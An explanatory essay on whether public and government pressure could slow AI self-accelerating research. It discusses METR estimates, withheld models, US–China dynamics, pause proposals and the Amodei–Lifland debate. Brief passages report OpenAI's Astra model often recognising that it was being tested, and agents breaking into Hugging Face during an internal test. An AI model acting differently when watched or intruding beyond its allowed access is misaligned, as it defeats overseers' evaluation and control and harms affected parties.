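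METR's estimate doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because AI assistants could double the speed of research once and then add little more. The estimate also uses Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

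Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the 1.9-fold rise in progress. Staff may overestimate their productivity, as people often do, or something other than their time may now be the main limit on progress. The figures also cover different periods, because 1.9 is an average since October 2025 and the staff were describing a recent model. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but a bottleneck could still slow research.

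Researchers have suggested several things that could limit a takeoff. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a huge automated workforce is useful only if it can divide the work and combine the results. Data could be another limit. AI can produce its own training material in programming and mathematics because it can check its answers there, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes doubts that this will work as well in other fields.

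The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently become very good at, because both reward extreme persistence in trying many fairly easy ideas. Chan and colleagues also cite estimates that favour a self-sustaining loop. METR's findings make it hard to deny that AI already speeds up its own development, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the process would keep accelerating without people.

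Which kinds of pressure could work depends on whether AI research keeps needing more chips, money and data from outside the company. If it does, campaigners, investors and local officials have something to withhold. If better software is enough to sustain a takeoff, the company could continue in data centres it already has, and only rules on its internal work would slow it much.

### When companies withhold their models

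Pressure that stops a release could slow research by cutting the income that pays for the developer's computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Products also reassure investors. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects investors to increase spending in steps, checking the returns from each product before funding the next increase. A company with nothing to sell would have to persuade them with demonstrations alone.

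But a company that serves fewer customers has more computing power left for research. Suppose it uses 60% of its computing for research and 40% for customers. If it stopped serving customers, its research computing would rise by two-thirds, for as long as it could pay the bills. That might be attractive for a few months near the end of a race.

A company that withholds only its newest model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, keeps most of its revenue and still needs computing power to serve its customers. OpenAI's decision probably did little to speed up or slow down research.

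Withholding models has a clearer effect on what the public knows. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The general acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone following the company through its products would therefore have underestimated its progress in the months when Amodei called for a slowdown. If public objections lead companies to release less, the public will also see less of the evidence that might cause further objections.

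### What a lasting slowdown would need

Pressure can slow a takeoff substantially only if it affects training and internal use, constrains all the leading developers, and lasts. Most successful objections to AI products met none of these conditions. The training pauses of 2026 only partly met the first, because the companies continued other research. The pauses also ended, or were due to end, within weeks.

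Pressure may need to bind only a fairly small number of companies. In *Homeostatic AI progress*, Leicht expects today's market leaders to keep driving at least the American frontier, because they have guaranteed access to scarce computing power and their models are already part of major software platforms. A rule that covered a handful of American companies could therefore slow the American frontier, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

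How much that matters depends on how far China is behind and how much it learns from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind, judging by public releases. The true gap may be about two months longer because American companies wait longer to release their best models. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by distilling American models.

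ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead less than many people think. If American companies held each model back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. Both conclusions rely on the distillation estimate, for which the evidence is thin. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If those safeguards hold, Chinese developers already depend less on American releases, and a further delay would slow them less.

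Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and argues that the cost of safety rules is too small to matter in comparison. That is plausible for rules that require tests and reports, but it doesn't show that the United States could pause by itself for several years without losing its lead.

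Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it doesn't limit AI training.

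Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would work. Five countries were recognised as having nuclear weapons when the non-proliferation treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits mainly American military protection for keeping that number low. Whatever the cause, four more countries in over fifty years is slow, and a similar rate of spread for AI would give safety researchers a lot of time. A harder problem for an AI treaty is that software is easier to copy and hide than a weapons programme.

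*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments have real leverage over frontier AI because it needs so many chips from such a specialised supply chain. It also warns against assuming that political will must stay as low as it is now, since this could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. In a fast takeoff, that change may come too late.

A restriction also has to end in a way that preserves the time it gained. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers limits on the computing power used for training. If governments suddenly lift the limits, or companies evade them, progress will speed up and developers can catch up to where they would have been. For example, if companies kept buying chips during a six-month limit on large training runs, they could use all of them at once when it ended. They would catch up less if researchers need to learn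 something from each generation of models before they can build the next.

Nobody knows in advance when extra months would help safety research most, and a pause in 2026 could use up political support before more dangerous models exist. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore prefers limits that governments can adjust, such as a cap on computing power that rises at a variable rate. Public pressure is poorly suited to such adjustments because it tends to rise after an incident that people can understand, whether or not AI has reached a critical stage. It probably has the best chance of a lasting effect if it helps create a rule that officials can then tighten or relax.

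### The disagreement over how much time is enough

The AI Futures Project wants far more delay than any company has offered. Lifland thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

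The group's forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without social pressure, new laws or voluntary pauses, so they do not predict whether any of this will happen. If AI research becomes fully automated later than the group forecast, its model may still have been right about the technology. The simulated effects of waiting periods are also measured against a scenario in which nobody else slows down.

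The group has developed its proposed agreement in a scenario called "Plan A". Semafor's *View: A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years, with ways to catch countries that cheat. The article compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. But it supports the group's claim that existing AI could sustain years of economic growth during a pause, so people could keep the benefits they already get.

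Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He rarely mentions international coordination in his November essay, and Lifland infers from this that he thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. But in September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research. By Lifland's estimates, the 60-to-90-day wait would provide two to five months of that time. The rest would have to come from Amodei's other proposals, such as letting the government block dangerous training.

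Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Several modest delays could add up to enough time if careful engineering and a year of research can make superintelligence safe, but not if the problem takes a decade. Mowshowitz complains in his response to the essay that Amodei asserts the optimistic view without really arguing for it. Lifland's estimate of many years is also a judgement, since nobody has solved the problem yet.

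The Institute for Progress is more cautious. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support preparing now for a slowdown in case automated research proves dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting danger thresholds and, if AI crosses one, encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They also fear that a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Strong public pressure could therefore slow AI while making it harder to slow only the most dangerous parts.

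Others think rivalry will defeat voluntary restraint. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that each week of delay lets rivals win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all would prefer a slower race. It reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

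A company that paused alone might still persuade others to follow, or convince politicians that the danger was real. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview seems to have had some effect of that kind on officials. But Anthropic could point to specific software flaws, and a general pause over vaguer fears might look like a publicity stunt. The pauses of 2026 are evidence that rivalry doesn't prevent all restraint. They lasted only weeks, though, and a leading company could lose that much time without falling far behind, so they don't show that a company would give up its lead.

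Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the whole debate gives too much weight to the speed of research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations need time to build useful products, adopt them safely and reorganise their work. Davidson similarly distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and notes that decisions about deployment affect the takeoff in impact much more.

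If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, pressure from patients, bank customers and workers could matter a good deal, even though it seems the weakest kind in a race between laboratories. They can object to a particular use of AI and slow its spread, even if they never influence a training run. *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion article in Mint, offers some evidence of slow adoption, observing that AI can now solve research problems in mathematics while the author's bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer.

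Slow adoption offers less protection against AI that developers use internally. A company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary security measures and human oversight to contain such systems. Their argument that society has decades to adapt therefore depends on those controls working inside a few companies, where customers have the least influence.
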